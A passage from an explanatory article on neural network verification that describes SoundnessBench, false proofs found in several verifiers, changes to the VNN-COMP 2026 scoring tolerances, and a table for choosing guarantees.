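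- It should give the right label to inputs that an attack finds elsewhere in the region. Training reused the attack's inputs from the latest 300 rounds, so that fixing one weakness didn't reopen another.

Both techniques helped hide counterexamples. Training that used only the newest attack inputs produced no hidden counterexamples in the tests. Without a limit on the margin, at most 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit.

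The researchers then attacked each region much harder, using 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps from each, and a separate collection of attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. This left 26 networks with 206 false properties. They added 260 properties without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

Three verifiers returned false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each "proved" up to ten false properties of networks with average pooling, a step that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools used the same software library, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. When patches did either, the library computed invalid bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

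The 2023 version of Marabou made more errors. It returned false proofs for 19 of 20 false properties of transformers and for all ten false properties of one network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used the Gurobi solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers.

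SoundnessBench is better at catching programming errors than rounding errors. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they narrowed the input region and the neurons' ranges, the first false proof appeared only after they had cut the widths by 26–50%. When they instead made the tools discard random pieces during branch and bound, the first false proof appeared at 38–45%. A verifier that skipped a third of the pieces could therefore have passed, and rounding errors are usually far smaller than that.

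Tools can also eventually find hidden counterexamples. The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark with two networks and 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple's basic attack found none. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this version, so its tool's result is weaker evidence than Vibecheck's.

### How a tolerance lets opposite verdicts both count

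The scoring in 2026 was the same as in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In both years the organisers ignored the output a tool reported for its counterexample and relied on their own run. But they changed how close to a violation the result had to be.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it missed the required conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance. This allowed for small differences between the tool's arithmetic and the organisers', but it also meant that a true claim could be refuted. For example, the small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) always stays below 0.50005, because its maximum is 0.5. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, any input where g(x) is at least 0.49995 counts as a counterexample to that claim, including x = 0.5. Two tools could therefore give opposite verdicts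 and both get full points.

A tolerance on the input has the same effect. If the region ends at x = 0.3, then g never exceeds 0.3 there, so the claim that g stays below 0.30005 is true. At x = 0.3001, just outside the region, g is 0.3001. If the tolerance allows that input, it counts as a counterexample to the true claim.

The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and sorted counterexamples by the output from a fixed version of the software that runs the networks:

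- If the output meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "holds" lose points.
- If the output misses the conditions by at most 10^−4, the counterexample still earns full points, but it doesn't count against tools that answered "holds".
- If it misses by more, the verdict is wrong.

Opposite verdicts can therefore still both earn points in borderline cases, but a near miss can no longer establish that the property is false.

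Under the new rule, a tool can still be penalised for a correct proof, because the organisers' software also rounds. If rounding raises a score from just below the threshold to the threshold itself, a tool that correctly proved the property in exact arithmetic loses 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that standardising the software makes such results repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is right.

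The rules also give no credit for protecting a proof against rounding. A tool gains points by settling more problems in the time available, and it loses none for using ordinary rounding unless this causes an error that someone detects. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, although only its CPU version protects against rounding.

### Choosing a guarantee

In aviation, a user may need more than a correct verdict. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark of three networks that predict how long a component will last. The company notes that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification before the authorities will approve them. It calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions, citing *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*,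 a 2023 report it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

The benchmark's three kinds of properties require the prediction to stay stable when sensor readings change slightly, move in the right direction when a reading changes steadily, and stay within an expected range for given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 properties and finding violations of the other 17. Current verifiers can therefore handle networks of this size, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. But a competition verdict alone does not give an authority evidence it can check. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every "holds" verdict.

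The table suggests a guarantee for five common needs.

| Need | Suitable guarantee | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | One-sided bounds from interval arithmetic or a Lipschitz constant, because the program has to compute them many times | A sound verifier for the finished network |
| One safety property of a small controller | A deterministic verdict from branch and bound, which is often practical with few inputs | A run of the deployed network on any counterexample |
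| Measuring a safe radius | Converging bounds, with proofs raising the lower bound and counterexamples reducing the upper bound | A proven Lipschitz constant or sound verifier for the lower bound |
| A certification file | A "holds" verdict from any sound method, with a proof certificate | An independent check of the certificate, and evidence that the result covers the running network |
| A network from an untrusted source | A one-sided or deterministic proof that includes a limit on the running network's rounding errors | The exact software, precision and hardware that the proof covers, since a supplier could exploit any difference |
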